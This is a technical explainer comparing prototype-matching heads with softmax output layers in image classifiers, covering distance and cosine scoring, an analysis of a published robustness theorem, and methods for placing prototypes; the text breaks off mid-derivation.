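# Prototype-matching heads in place of the softmax output layer in image classifiers

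## What a classification head does and what prototype matching changes

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or ten kinds of object. The accurate ones are mostly deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations called layers. Training on labelled examples determines the layers' settings, called weights. The backbone, which makes up nearly all of the network, turns the image into a list of D numbers called the feature vector, h. The classification head, often a single layer, turns h into a decision about the class.

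A prototype head replaces the softmax output layer. It stores one or more points per class in the same D-dimensional space as the feature vector h, and it assigns the image the class of the nearest point. The rest of the network can stay the same. Its proponents expect several benefits, including better behaviour on images the network should not try to classify and on images altered to fool it.

(Where the backbone stops is partly convention. Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018), in *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers*, count the whole stack of fully connected layers after the image-processing layers as the classifier, while *KoALA* (2025), which describes a detector for doctored images, counts only the final layer. The narrower usage suits prototype heads, since they take the place of the final layer alone.)

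### The usual head

He, Zhang and colleagues introduced the ResNet family of backbones in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), and the 18-layer version appears repeatedly in work on prototype heads. Its last image-processing stage produces 512 grids of numbers, each 7 by 7. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. An averaging step then replaces each grid with its mean, so the head receives only 512 numbers about the image (D = 512).

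Suppose there are ten classes, so K = 10. The usual head is a linear layer, which holds a list of 512 weights $w_k$ and one extra number $b_k$ for each class k, and computes

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k .$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result $z_k$ is the logit, or raw score, of class k. Ten classes give ten logits, and the head has 10 × 512 + 10 = 5,130 adjustable numbers, compared with roughly eleven million in the backbone.

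Logits can be any size and either sign, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}} .$$

With three classes and logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 100 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities sum to one over the K known classes for every image, so a softmax head has no output for "none of these".

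Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. The standard choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. In the three-class example, the cross-entropy is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and about 2.41 if the third is. Training computes how the loss would change with each weight and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

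In the linear layer, this shift adds a small multiple of h to the correct class's weight list, in proportion to how far that class's probability falls short of one, and subtracts a small multiple of h from every other class's list, in proportion to the probability that class received. The same error signal then passes back through the backbone, so the features and the head adapt to each other. Saralajew and colleagues count this joint training among the main strengths of neural networks, and any substitute for the softmax head has to preserve it.

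### Matching against prototypes

A class prototype is a point in feature space, written m, that stands for a class. Fostiropoulos and Itti (2022), in *Supervised Contrastive Prototype Learning*, set the head up in its general form: K classes with C prototypes each, all of them lists of D numbers. Write $m_{ij}$ for prototype j of class i. The head measures the distance from h to every prototype and picks the class that owns the closest one:

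$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{i} \; \min_{j} \; \lVert h - m_{ij} \rVert^2 .$$

The double bars denote ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which the formula squares. (Fostiropoulos and Itti write "sim", for similarity, where this formula has the squared distance, but they take a minimum over it, so in the decision rule it has to work as a distance.)

Suppose the feature space is two-dimensional, the prototypes of classes A, B and C are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), and the backbone maps an image to h = (1, 1). The squared distances are 2, 10 and 5, so the image is assigned to A. If class C has a second prototype at (1, 2), its squared distance from h is 1, and the image is assigned to C, even though C's first prototype is still farther away than A's. Using several prototypes per class lets a class occupy separate regions of feature space, and an image needs to be near only one of them.

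In the ten-class example, one prototype per class means ten points in a 512-dimensional space, or 5,120 stored numbers. The softmax head stores only ten more, so the two heads are nearly the same size. Both store 512 numbers for each class. The softmax head treats them as a direction and scores h by how far it extends that way, while the prototype head treats them as a location and measures how close h is to it. A logit can grow without limit as h gets longer, but a distance can't fall below zero, which it reaches only when h equals the prototype.

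The decision rule doesn't require probabilities, but training and confidence estimates usually do. The common way to get them is to apply softmax to the negative squared distances instead of logits, which is called a distance softmax. The unnormalised distance remains available as a second signal, and much of the case for these heads depends on it.

These prototypes represent whole images, whereas the network in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) compares parts of an image with prototypical parts to explain its decisions.

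### Where the idea came from

Classifying by distance is much older than deep networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) traces it to methods of the last century such as k-nearest neighbours, which compares a new example with every stored training example, and the nearest-class-mean (or nearest-centroid) classifier. The latter learns only the average of each class's training examples and assigns a new example to the class whose average is closest. It works when each class forms a rough ball around its mean, and it struggles when a class is stretched out or comes in several clumps.

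The Finnish computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen made the points themselves learnable in 1988, with a method called learning vector quantization (LVQ). Each class gets a few labelled prototypes. The algorithm takes one training example x at a time and finds the nearest prototype, the winner. If the winner has the right label it moves a small step towards x, and if it has the wrong label it moves a small step away:

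$$m \leftarrow m \pm \alpha\,(x - m),$$

where α is the step size. The family resemblance to the softmax head's update is plain, since there too the correct class moves with the example and the wrong ones move against it. But the softmax update keeps adding multiples of h, and so the weights can keep growing, whereas an LVQ prototype that has reached its example has nowhere further to go.

Kohonen's original rule was a heuristic with no loss function. According to Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, this made it sensitive to where the prototypes start, slow to converge and unstable. In 1995, Sato and Yamada published Generalized LVQ, which replaced the rule with a differentiable loss, so the prototypes could in principle be trained by the same gradient method as a neural network. Few people outside the field took this up. Nova and Estévez describe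 a small but active community, and their search in November 2013 found 665 journal articles with the method's name in the title or abstract.

Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between images. A photograph shifted sideways by a few pixels may be farther from the original than a picture of something else is. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) state in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that Euclidean distance in the input space is not meaningful for image data. Prototype methods therefore needed good features before they could work well on images.

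LeNet-5, a 1998 convolutional network for reading handwritten characters, combined the two. It ended in one unit per class, and each unit computed the squared Euclidean distance between an 84-number feature vector and a target vector. The target was a stylised 7-by-12-pixel bitmap of the character, which the network's designers drew by hand and held fixed, at least at first. Part of their reasoning, which reappeared two decades later, was that such a unit responds only within a limited region, so an input that is not a character would probably fall outside every region.

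Meanwhile, *Distance-Based Image Classification* showed that the nearest-class-mean rule could scale. With a learned way of measuring distance, the rule was competitive with linear classifiers on ImageNet data with more than a million training images in 1,000 classes. The method was attractive because adding a new class only requires computing its mean.

*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) applies prototype matching to few-shot learning, where the classifier must recognize classes that were absent from training, given only a handful of examples of each, perhaps just one. The network embeds those examples, averages the embeddings in each class to get its prototype, and classifies a new image by a softmax over the negative distances from its embedding to the prototypes. Each training step imitates this task by drawing a random subset of classes, computing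 prototypes from a few examples of each, and measuring the loss on other examples from the same classes. The network computes prototypes afresh for each set of classes instead of storing them as weights, and it learns a feature space in which class averages make good prototypes.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, returned to ordinary classification with a fixed list of classes. They replaced the softmax layer of a convolutional network with learnable prototypes and trained the prototypes and backbone together from raw images. (The paper swaps the letters, using C for the number of classes and K for the number of prototypes in each.) They believed they were the first to combine prototype classifiers with deep convolutional networks for both accuracy and robustness. That claim needs a small qualification because LeNet-5 had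 already used prototypes, though they were hand-drawn rather than learned. In the same year, Saralajew and colleagues, starting from LVQ, proposed much the same design, with an LVQ layer as the final layer of a deep network. They published the framework before finishing any experiments, hoping to start a discussion between the two research communities.

Fostiropoulos and Itti introduced the name "Prototype Classification Head". They train the head with a loss that pulls each feature vector towards the nearest prototype of its own class and pushes it away from the nearest prototype of every other class. They present it as a part that can be added to any existing backbone without changing the backbone. In a newer variant from November 2026, Khan and colleagues attached an LVQ-type head to a backbone they had trained to limit how far a small change in the image can move h.

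### What proponents claim for it

Three claims recur in this literature.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Yang and colleagues claim that prototype matching achieves clean accuracy comparable to or better than that of a softmax head, but say that a large gain was never the purpose.

The second claim is that a prototype head is better at rejecting unfamiliar inputs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the training classes or comes from a different source than the training images. Yang and colleagues argue that a softmax network divides the entire feature space among the known classes, so it assigns an image of something new to one of them, often with high confidence. Fostiropoulos and Itti report a pretrained ResNet that put 99% of uniform random noise into a single class, number 104. If training instead gathers each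 class closely around its prototypes, most of the space is left empty, and a large distance to the nearest prototype can be a reason to reject the input. Yang and colleagues add a loss term to gather the classes this way, and they do not expect nearest-prototype matching alone to do it.

The third claim is resistance to adversarial images. These are images altered within a small stated limit, for instance by at most 8/255 of the brightness range at any pixel, so that the classifier gets them wrong. Both groups start from this problem, but Yang and colleagues did not attack their network. Their experiments covered rejection, adding new classes and small training sets. Fostiropoulos and Itti did run attacks, and report much better resistance than their baselines without training on adversarial images, the standard remedy, which takes a lot of computation.

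For the second and third claims, both papers criticize the softmax head for fixing the output length at K, but for different reasons. Yang and colleagues object that K fixes the list of categories in advance, as if no others existed. Fostiropoulos and Itti object that K fixes the number of dimensions in which the classifier decides. In the ten-class example, the softmax head reduces 512 features to ten logits and classifies from those, while a prototype head classifies in a space whose dimension D the designer chooses. Fostiropoulos and Itti argue that a larger D makes the classifier more robust.

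## Choosing the score: the geometry of distance and cosine matching

Fostiropoulos and Itti argue for a larger D on the assumption that a prototype head uses feature dimensions that a softmax head discards. Whether it does depends on the score, the formula that turns h and the prototypes into one number per class. The assumption fails under the most common score, the distance softmax with one prototype per class, because the head is then an ordinary softmax head in different notation.

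### The distance softmax as a linear layer

Write $m_k$ for the single prototype of class k. The distance softmax is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{-\gamma \lVert h - m_k \rVert^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-\gamma \lVert h - m_j \rVert^2}} ,$$

where γ is a positive number, chosen by the designer, that controls how sharply probability falls with distance. Multiplying out the square gives

$$-\gamma \lVert h - m_k \rVert^2 = -\gamma \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\gamma\, m_k \cdot h - \gamma \lVert m_k \rVert^2 .$$

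The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, which depends only on differences between scores. This leaves a linear layer with weights $w_k = 2\gamma m_k$ and bias $b_k = -\gamma \lVert m_k \rVert^2$. Snell and colleagues pointed this out for their own few-shot method and guessed that the distance works well anyway because the backbone can learn all the non-linearity the task needs.

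For example, three classes in a two-dimensional feature space might have prototypes A = (2, 0), B = (−1, √3) and C = (−1, −√3), with γ = 1. The prototypes form an equilateral triangle around the origin, each at distance 2 from it. The equivalent linear layer has weights (4, 0), (−2, 2√3) and (−2, −2√3), and a bias of −4 for every class.

An image with h = (1, 0) has squared distances 1, 7 and 7, so class A gets probability 1/(1 + 2e⁻⁶), or about 0.995. The linear layer gives logits 0, −6 and −6, which produce the same probability.

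If the backbone instead puts an image at h = (10, 0), its distance to A is 8 rather than 1, and the squared distances are 64, 124 and 124. The gap between A's squared distance and the other two grows from 6 to 60, so A's probability is within about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ of 1. The head is far more confident about this image even though it is eight times as far from A.

The cross-entropy loss is lower at (10, 0) than at the prototype, (2, 0), so training keeps pushing h outwards after it has reached its prototype. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) traces this to the softmax function, and shows that softmax tends to scatter low-loss features thinly across the space. Normalization layers in the backbone, however, keep the features from growing without bound.

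### Turning a softmax head into a prototype head

The algebra also runs the other way. Pang and colleagues rewrite an ordinary softmax head as a distance softmax with γ = 1:

$$w_k \cdot h + b_k = \lVert h \rVert^2 - \lVert h - \tfrac{1}{2} w_k \rVert^2 + B_k , \qquad B_k = b_k + \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert w_k \rVert^2 .$$

Again $\lVert h \rVert^2$ cancels, so a softmax head already has prototypes at half its weight vectors. It also adds a constant $B_k$ to the score of each class $k$.

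The bonuses look like a real difference between the heads, but it is usually possible to get rid of them. Adding the same vector c to every class's weights adds c · h to every logit, which softmax ignores. (*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, this shift is the only freedom softmax adds to those a linear layer already has.) The shift moves every prototype by c/2 and changes the bonuses by different amounts. Making all the bonuses equal means solving

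$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_k - w_K) \cdot c = B_K - B_k \qquad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K-1 ,$$

which is K − 1 linear equations in the D entries of c. A solution always exists if none of the K − 1 difference vectors is a combination of the others, and that requires D ≥ K − 1. With ten classes and 512 features there is plenty of room.

If class A's bias in the example rises from −4 to −3, the equations give c = (−1/3, 0). Removing the bonus and shifting all three prototypes left by 1/6 therefore gives the same classifier, because the shift enlarges A's region by the same amount as the bonus did.

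With one prototype per class and D ≥ K − 1, the two heads therefore cover essentially the same set of classifiers. One can convert a trained softmax head, without retraining, into a prototype head that gives identical probabilities on every image, though the resulting prototypes may lie far from the training features. If a prototype head beats a softmax head on some test, the cause must be the course of training, an extra loss term, or a use of the distance itself, rather than the form of the classifier.

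### At most K − 1 directions matter

The class decision and all the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. For either head, the difference between class k and class K is

$$z_k - z_K = (w_k - w_K) \cdot h + (b_k - b_K) .$$

There are K − 1 such differences, and each depends on h along one direction, so the head's output depends on h along at most K − 1 directions, whatever D is. With ten classes and 512 features, h can change along at least 503 directions without affecting any probability.

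If the space in the example gains a third coordinate, equal to zero for all three prototypes, and the image is at h = (1, 0, 5), the squared distances become 26, 32 and 32. The gap is still 6 and A's probability is still 0.995, but the distance to A has increased from 1 to 5.1. Any nonzero third coordinate for the image would increase all three distances and leave the probabilities unchanged.

The boundary between two classes, where their logits are equal, is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Between A and B it is the line y = √3x. Yang and colleagues also derive a flat boundary for their own head, and they give it as the reason for their extra loss term.

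An attacker who wants to change the predicted class therefore has to move h in the same few directions under either head.

### Networks that behave like centroid classifiers anyway

Recent theory has come at this equivalence from the side of ordinary networks. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, trained small fully connected networks on images of digits, clothing and Japanese characters in which random noise had replaced most of the pixels, and then tested them on clean images. With 80% of the pixels replaced, accuracy was still around 70% or higher on all three datasets. For very wide networks under heavy noise, they derived the rule behind this. The network scores an image by its inner product with each class's average training image, after subtracting the overall average. That is a prototype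 rule, though nobody built a prototype head. (Strictly, the largest inner product picks out the nearest average only if the class averages have equal length.)

Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, took image features from large pretrained backbones and scored each image by the dot product of its features with each class's mean feature vector, scaled to length one. They compared this with a linear classifier trained on the same frozen features. Over 15 vision backbones on ImageNet, the trained classifier was ahead by 4.7 percentage points on average, but the gap varied a lot. It was 10 points for the smallest DINOv3 transformer, which was trained without labels, and 1.6 for a ResNet-50. For a ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B/16, the class means did very slightly better than the trained classifier.

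Plain class averages make good prototypes for some backbones and mediocre ones for others. A linear classifier can reproduce any rule that uses one prototype per class, so training the linear layer improves on the averages whenever they are not already close to optimal. Learning the prototypes should do the same.

### What does change

The clearest difference is the raw distance, which depends on all D coordinates of h, including those that cancel in the softmax. The images at (10, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have at least as high a probability of class A as the image at (1, 0), but they lie at distances 8 and 5.1 from the class A prototype, compared with 1 for (1, 0). A distance softmax computes this distance but loses it when normalizing, so a designer who wants to reject unfamiliar inputs has to read it before the softmax.

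Some heads convert distances to probabilities in a way that keeps information about how far the input is from the prototypes. In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2025) reviewed the main deep prototype architectures since LeNet-5 and found that almost all of them end in some form of radial-basis-function (RBF) network. Such a network turns each distance into a similarity, for instance $e^{-\gamma \lVert h - m_k \rVert^2}$, which is 1 at the prototype and falls to 0 far away. A linear layer then combines the similarities into class scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Far from every prototype, all the similarities are close to zero, so the class scores are nearly equal and the probabilities nearly uniform. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues use this property, which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf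 proved in 2019, to explain why such heads detect unfamiliar inputs well.

The distance softmax uses the same exponentials but divides them by their sum instead of passing them through a second softmax, and this removes the effect. At h = (10, 0) the similarities to A, B and C are about 10⁻²⁸, 10⁻⁵⁴ and 10⁻⁵⁴. Dividing by the sum gives A a probability of almost 1, whereas a softmax over the three near-zero numbers gives each class about one third. The proof therefore does not apply to the distance softmax, although people call both RBF heads.

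With the extra linear layer, the nearest prototype does not always determine the class. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues give the example of PIPNet, which matches parts of bird photographs to prototypes. Its average weight is 14.1 for blue jay and 8.7 for green jay, so a weaker match to a blue jay can produce a higher class score than a stronger match to a green jay.

*Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (Baek, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes each class's probability proportional to $1/d_k^{\,n}$, where $d_k$ is the distance from h to the class's prototype and n is a fixed exponent. No terms cancel in this formula, and the loss is lowest when h sits exactly on its prototype, so it doesn't push h outward as the ordinary softmax does. The predicted class is still the one with the nearest prototype, so the boundaries between classes are still flat.

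Baek and colleagues say that their distance layer can also solve problems a linear layer can't, but their demonstration shows the value of a bias. It uses five points in the plane, each its own class, with one point in the middle of the other four. The distance layer classifies all five correctly and the linear layer fails. That linear layer has no biases, so all its logits are zero at the origin. If the middle point is at the origin and the outer points are at (±1, ±1), a linear layer with weights 2m and biases −‖m‖², where m is the class's point, classifies all five correctly, since the outer classes get a bias of −2 and the middle class gets 0.

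In a distance softmax, each class's bias is tied to the length of its prototype. If A's prototype is lengthened from (2, 0) to (4, 0), its weight doubles to (8, 0). In a linear layer with an independent bias, this would raise A's logit at h = (1, 0) from 0 to 4. Here the bias also falls, from −4 to −16, so the logit drops to −8, below those of B and C. *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) uses this property on data in which some classes have many more training images than others. An ordinary softmax head can favour the common classes by lengthening their weight vectors, but the tied bias offsets any such gain, and the learned prototypes were very similar in length. With enough dimensions, a distance softmax can still represent almost any linear classifier, so the benefit of tying the bias must come from its effect on which classifier training finds.

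If the classes have different values of γ, then $\lVert h \rVert^2$ no longer cancels. Pang and colleagues show that the surfaces of equal loss between two classes then become spheres, and are flat only when the two classes have the same γ. With γ = 2 for class A and γ = 1 for B, A scores higher than B only inside a circle of radius 4.9 around (5, −√3). The image at (1, 0) is inside the circle. The image at (10, 0) is outside it, and is now classified as B or C.

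When each class has several prototypes, Yang and colleagues apply the distance softmax to all the prototypes at once and add up the probabilities of those in the same class. The $\lVert h \rVert^2$ term still cancels, so this amounts to a linear layer with one output per prototype, and with C prototypes per class the output depends on at most KC − 1 directions. But the boundaries between classes can now bend. Suppose class A has a second prototype at (−4, 0). On the horizontal axis, the nearest prototype then belongs to class A left of −2, to class B or C between −2 and 0, and to class A again right of 0. No linear head can do this, because if it assigns two points to a class, it also assigns every point on the line between them to that class.

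A deep backbone can usually bend the class boundaries itself, and extra prototypes per class seem to help little. In Fostiropoulos and Itti's runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, clean accuracy fell from 88.1% with two prototypes per class to 85.8% with five and 83.8% with ten.

### Cosine scoring

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. It measures the angle between them and ignores their lengths. For unit vectors ĥ and m̂,

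$$\lVert \hat{h} - \hat{m} \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\hat{h} \cdot \hat{m} ,$$

so ranking classes by distance or by cosine gives the same order once a head has normalized both sides. *OPAL* (2026), a head with unit-length features and class anchors, leaves cosine out of its comparison of distance functions for this reason.

When the prototypes have equal length but the features do not, as in the running example, distance and cosine matching still choose the same class, because the length of h scales all the dot products equally. Assuming that the scatter around each class mean is equal in all directions, *POUR* (2025) shows that the nearest-mean, linear and cosine rules all coincide under neural collapse, the idealized end state of training in which each class's features shrink onto their mean and the class means are equally spread out. Distance and cosine matching can disagree when the prototypes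 differ in length. If A is stretched to (4, 0), distance matching assigns the image at (1, 0) to B or C, while cosine matching assigns it to A.

The four scoring methods give different probabilities even when they predict the same class. The table shows the probability of class A for the three example images under each method. The RBF head multiplies its similarities by 10 before the softmax, the inverse-distance score uses n = 2, and the cosine head applies a distance softmax with γ = 2 to unit vectors.

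| Image | Distance to A | Distance softmax | RBF head | Inverse distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = (1, 0) | 1 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.995 |
| h = (10, 0) | 8 | ≈ 1 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.995 |
| h = (1, 0, 5) | 5.1 | 0.995 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

All four choose A every time. The cosine head gives (10, 0) the same probability as (1, 0) because it discards length, but it does respond to the third coordinate, which turns h away from the plane of the prototypes. It can therefore help detect inputs with an unfamiliar direction, but not inputs that are unusual only in length.

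Cosine scores are also bounded, so they need a larger γ than distances do. With γ = 1, the cosine head in the example could never give A a probability above 0.91, however good the match.

Published comparisons of the two scores disagree, partly because their settings differ. Snell and colleagues found that Euclidean distance was much better than cosine in few-shot tests, both for their own method and for an earlier one. They attribute this to their use of class averages as prototypes. Squared Euclidean distance is a Bregman divergence, a type of measure for which the average of a set of points has the smallest total distance to the set. Cosine distance is not a Bregman divergence, so a class average need not be the point with the smallest total distance. The lack of γ in their formula may also have contributed. If the cosine runs used the formula unchanged, the correct class could not have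 reached a probability of 0.3 in a training step with 20 classes.

With learned prototypes, the advantage tends to shift from Euclidean distance to cosine. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of distances in Baek and colleagues' inverse-distance formula, changing only the head and keeping the backbone, data and training schedule fixed. Cosine was the most reliable for accuracy across five image datasets and four backbones, usually matching or beating both Euclidean distance and an ordinary softmax head. On TinyImageNet, the hardest of the datasets, the softmax head remained a strong baseline. For networks that compare parts of images, *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) cites earlier work on ProtoPNeXt as showing that switching from Euclidean to cosine similarity was the main reason for these networks' best accuracy.

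Fostiropoulos and Itti's experiments suggest that the choice of score matters mostly in training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with Euclidean distance had a clean accuracy of 89.0% whether they scored test images by distance or by cosine. A network trained and tested with cosine had an accuracy of 82.3%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the corresponding drop was smaller, from 94.9% to 93.7%.

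If the prototypes are learned and only accuracy matters, cosine matching with a tuned γ looks like a sensible default. Euclidean distance is the better choice if the prototypes are class averages, or if the head will later use the raw distance to reject inputs.

### Does a longer feature vector make the head robust?

Fostiropoulos and Itti argue that the K-dimensional logit vector is too short to hold all the independent information in an image, so the classes become entangled and a small disturbance can mix them up. Their Theorem 1 is meant to show that a larger D improves robustness.

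The theorem concerns similarity functions that are symmetric, that add over vectors, so that

$$\mathrm{sim}(x + \delta, m) = \mathrm{sim}(x, m) + \mathrm{sim}(\delta, m) ,$$

and that go to plus or minus infinity as D grows. It counts an input as correctly classified when its similarity to its prototype exceeds a threshold α. It then asserts that, for some α and some prototype, as D goes to infinity no perturbation δ of the feature vector can take a correctly classified input below the threshold.

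With the dot product, the score of h + δ against a prototype m is the sum of the separate scores of h and δ. Squared Euclidean distance, which their main experiments use, does not have this property. For example, if h = δ = (1, 0) and m = (2, 0), the squared distance from h + δ to m is 0, but the squared distances from h and δ to m sum to 2. Cosine similarity, which never exceeds 1, isn't additive either.

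But the theorem fails for the dot product too. If δ = −h, the perturbed vector is zero, so its similarity to every prototype is zero, which is below any positive α at any D. The proof rules this out only because of a sign error. It assumes that α − sim(δ, m) > α, so sim(δ, m) should be negative, but it then reverses the inequality, concludes that sim(δ, m) is positive, and lets it grow to plus infinity.

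Even a corrected version would not directly apply to an attacker who changes pixels, because the theorem's δ is a change to the features. How far a change of 8/255 per pixel moves h depends on the backbone, and the theorem has no term for that.

The premise that a softmax head has too few dimensions is also wrong. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 features, about fifty times its ten logits, and a prototype head reduces them just as much, to ten distances with nine independent differences. Fostiropoulos and Itti's own experiments use D = 64, fewer dimensions than the standard backbone provides.

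They did vary D on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results in percent, including accuracy under two attacks that may change each pixel by up to 8/255. The one-step attack shifts all pixels once in the direction that raises the loss, and the seven-step attack repeats this with smaller shifts.

| D | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | Seven-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.4 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 83.1 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
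| 64 (base setting) | 89.0 | 27.4 | 5.2 |

All three columns rise with D. However, ten classes can use up to nine directions, and both of the small settings are below nine. These runs give the classes less space than an ordinary softmax head would use, so it's unsurprising that all three measures are lower, including clean accuracy. The ablation can show that too small a D does harm, but showing that a D beyond the number of classes helps would require several settings above nine, such as 16, 64 and 512, and it has only one.

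The robust figures are questionable in any case. The paper's main results give 31.6% for the seven-step attack on what should be the same model, 26 points away from the ablation's figure. Clean accuracy is the same to three decimals, and the only stated difference is that the ablation trained for 100 epochs. This unexplained gap is about twice the largest difference in either attack column. A parallel ablation on SVHN can't settle the matter, since its five attack results for D = 8 are identical to the CIFAR-10 results for five prototypes per class. One of the two rows must be a copying mistake, probably the SVHN one.

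Extra dimensions can help a centroid classifier when the features of each class scatter around their mean in random directions. In Avidan and colleagues' theory, accuracy then stays near perfect until the scatter, relative to the length of the class mean, reaches roughly $\sqrt{D / \ln K}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $K$ the number of classes. This threshold rises with $D$ because the scatter is spread over more directions that don't affect the classification.

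Real features don't scatter like that. In a DINOv3 backbone with 4,096 features and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, much of the harmful variation runs along the mean of the image's own class and the means of a few similar classes. When Avidan and colleagues randomly rotated each class's scatter around its mean without changing its size, average accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%, so all the errors had come from the direction of the scatter.

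D protects against random scatter but not against an adversary, who chooses the direction of the perturbation. Robustness to random noise therefore does not imply robustness to attack, although Fostiropoulos and Itti treat the two as going together. If h sits on its own prototype, the shortest path to the boundary runs towards the nearest rival prototype and is half the distance between the two. In the three-class example that length is 1.73, regardless of the number of coordinates. Widening this margin means moving the prototypes apart relative to the spread of the features.

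## Placing the class prototypes

The distance between prototypes limits how far h can move before the predicted class changes, so the designer has to decide where to put the prototypes. The designer can train them together with the backbone, set each one to the average of its class's features and update it during training, or fix them before training starts.

### Learning the prototypes with the network

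Yang and colleagues and Fostiropoulos and Itti treat the prototypes as weights like any others. Suppose the head uses the distance softmax with a cross-entropy loss and one prototype per class. A training step of size η on an image of class y then makes these changes:

$$m_y \leftarrow m_y + 2\eta\gamma\,(1 - p_y)(h - m_y), \qquad m_k \leftarrow m_k - 2\eta\gamma\, p_k\,(h - m_k) \quad (k \neq y).$$

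The prototype of the correct class moves towards h, by less as the prediction improves. Every other prototype moves away from h in proportion to the predicted probability of its class. Kohonen's rule also moved prototypes towards or away from h, but it moved only the nearest one, with a step size that did not depend on the probabilities.

The moves away from h are essential. Pang and colleagues point to the centre loss, a 2016 method that only pulls features and class centres together. Used alone, it lets all the features and centres shrink to zero, which makes the classes indistinguishable.

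Learned prototypes also need a starting point. For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues started them all at zero, which looks like a mistake, since the ten prototypes then coincide and every class gets probability 1/10. The backbone receives no gradient at all in the first step. The prototypes do, however. If the batch holds equal numbers of images from all K classes and the step averages over the batch, the changes above add up to

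$$m_k = \frac{2\eta\gamma}{K}\,(\bar h_k - \bar h) ,$$

where $\bar h_k$ is the mean feature vector of class k in the batch and $\bar h$ is the mean over the whole batch. After one step, each prototype already points from the overall average towards its own class average. Starting at zero is therefore much like starting at the class means, on a small scale.

On a dataset of handwritten Chinese characters with 3,755 classes, Yang and colleagues started each prototype at the mean of its class's training features. They give no reason, but the choice seems sensible because a single batch contains few of the classes. If the prototypes started at zero, the first update would use no examples from most of their classes.

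Fostiropoulos and Itti start from random points, unrelated to where the untrained backbone puts each class. They list poor convergence early in training as a limitation and suggest a warm-up method.

Random starts do have one advantage, which is that they give each of a class's prototypes a different starting point. If the prototypes all start at zero, or all at the class mean, the summed distance softmax gives them identical gradients at every step and they never separate. Clustering can also provide different starting points.

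### Recomputing class averages

The average of a class's features is a natural prototype, but it goes out of date whenever the backbone changes. Recomputing it exactly would take a pass over the whole training set after every step. In *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2022) use running averages instead.

Their head keeps four "sub-centroids" per class on ImageNet. At each step the training program takes the features of each class in the current batch and divides them into four clusters of equal size. Equal sizes prevent all the images from landing in one cluster. It then moves each sub-centroid p a little towards the mean $\bar x$ of its cluster:

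$$p \leftarrow \mu\, p + (1 - \mu)\,\bar x .$$

The probabilities come from a softmax over the negative distances to the nearest sub-centroid of each class. The loss trains only the backbone, as the head has no weights of its own. A batch of 256 images can't include all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the program stores features from earlier batches and clusters those too. All this slows training by about 5%.

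Accuracy was highest when the averages moved slowly. With a ResNet-101 on ImageNet, it was 77.80% at μ = 0.999, where μ is the fraction of a sub-centroid's old value kept at each update. At that setting, a sub-centroid takes about 690 updates to lose half of its old value. Accuracy fell to 76.41% at μ = 0.9 and to 73.82% at μ = 0, which uses only the latest clusters. It was also lower at μ = 0.9999, at 77.31%, so the averages can move too slowly. The stored features mattered less, adding 0.3 points.

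Wang and colleagues also replaced each sub-centroid with the closest real training image for the last 10 of 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The accuracy of a ResNet-50 dropped only from 76.49% to 76.37%, and each prediction was based on images a person could look at.

### Fixing the points before training

Learned prototypes and class averages both follow features that keep changing during training. If the prototypes are fixed, the backbone has to move the features to them. A flexible backbone can usually do that wherever the prototypes are, so only their arrangement relative to one another matters. Fixed prototypes also can't collapse together, so the loss only has to pull each feature vector towards its own prototype, as Pang and colleagues' Max-Mahalanobis centre loss does.

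Mettes, van der Pol and Snoek (2019), in *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks*, put all the prototypes on a sphere of radius one and look for the arrangement in which the two most similar prototypes are as dissimilar as possible:

$$\min_{m_1,\dots,m_K} \; \max_{i \neq j} \; m_i \cdot m_j , \qquad \lVert m_i \rVert = 1 .$$

The largest cosine can never go below −1/(K − 1). To see this, add up all the prototypes. The squared length of the sum can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

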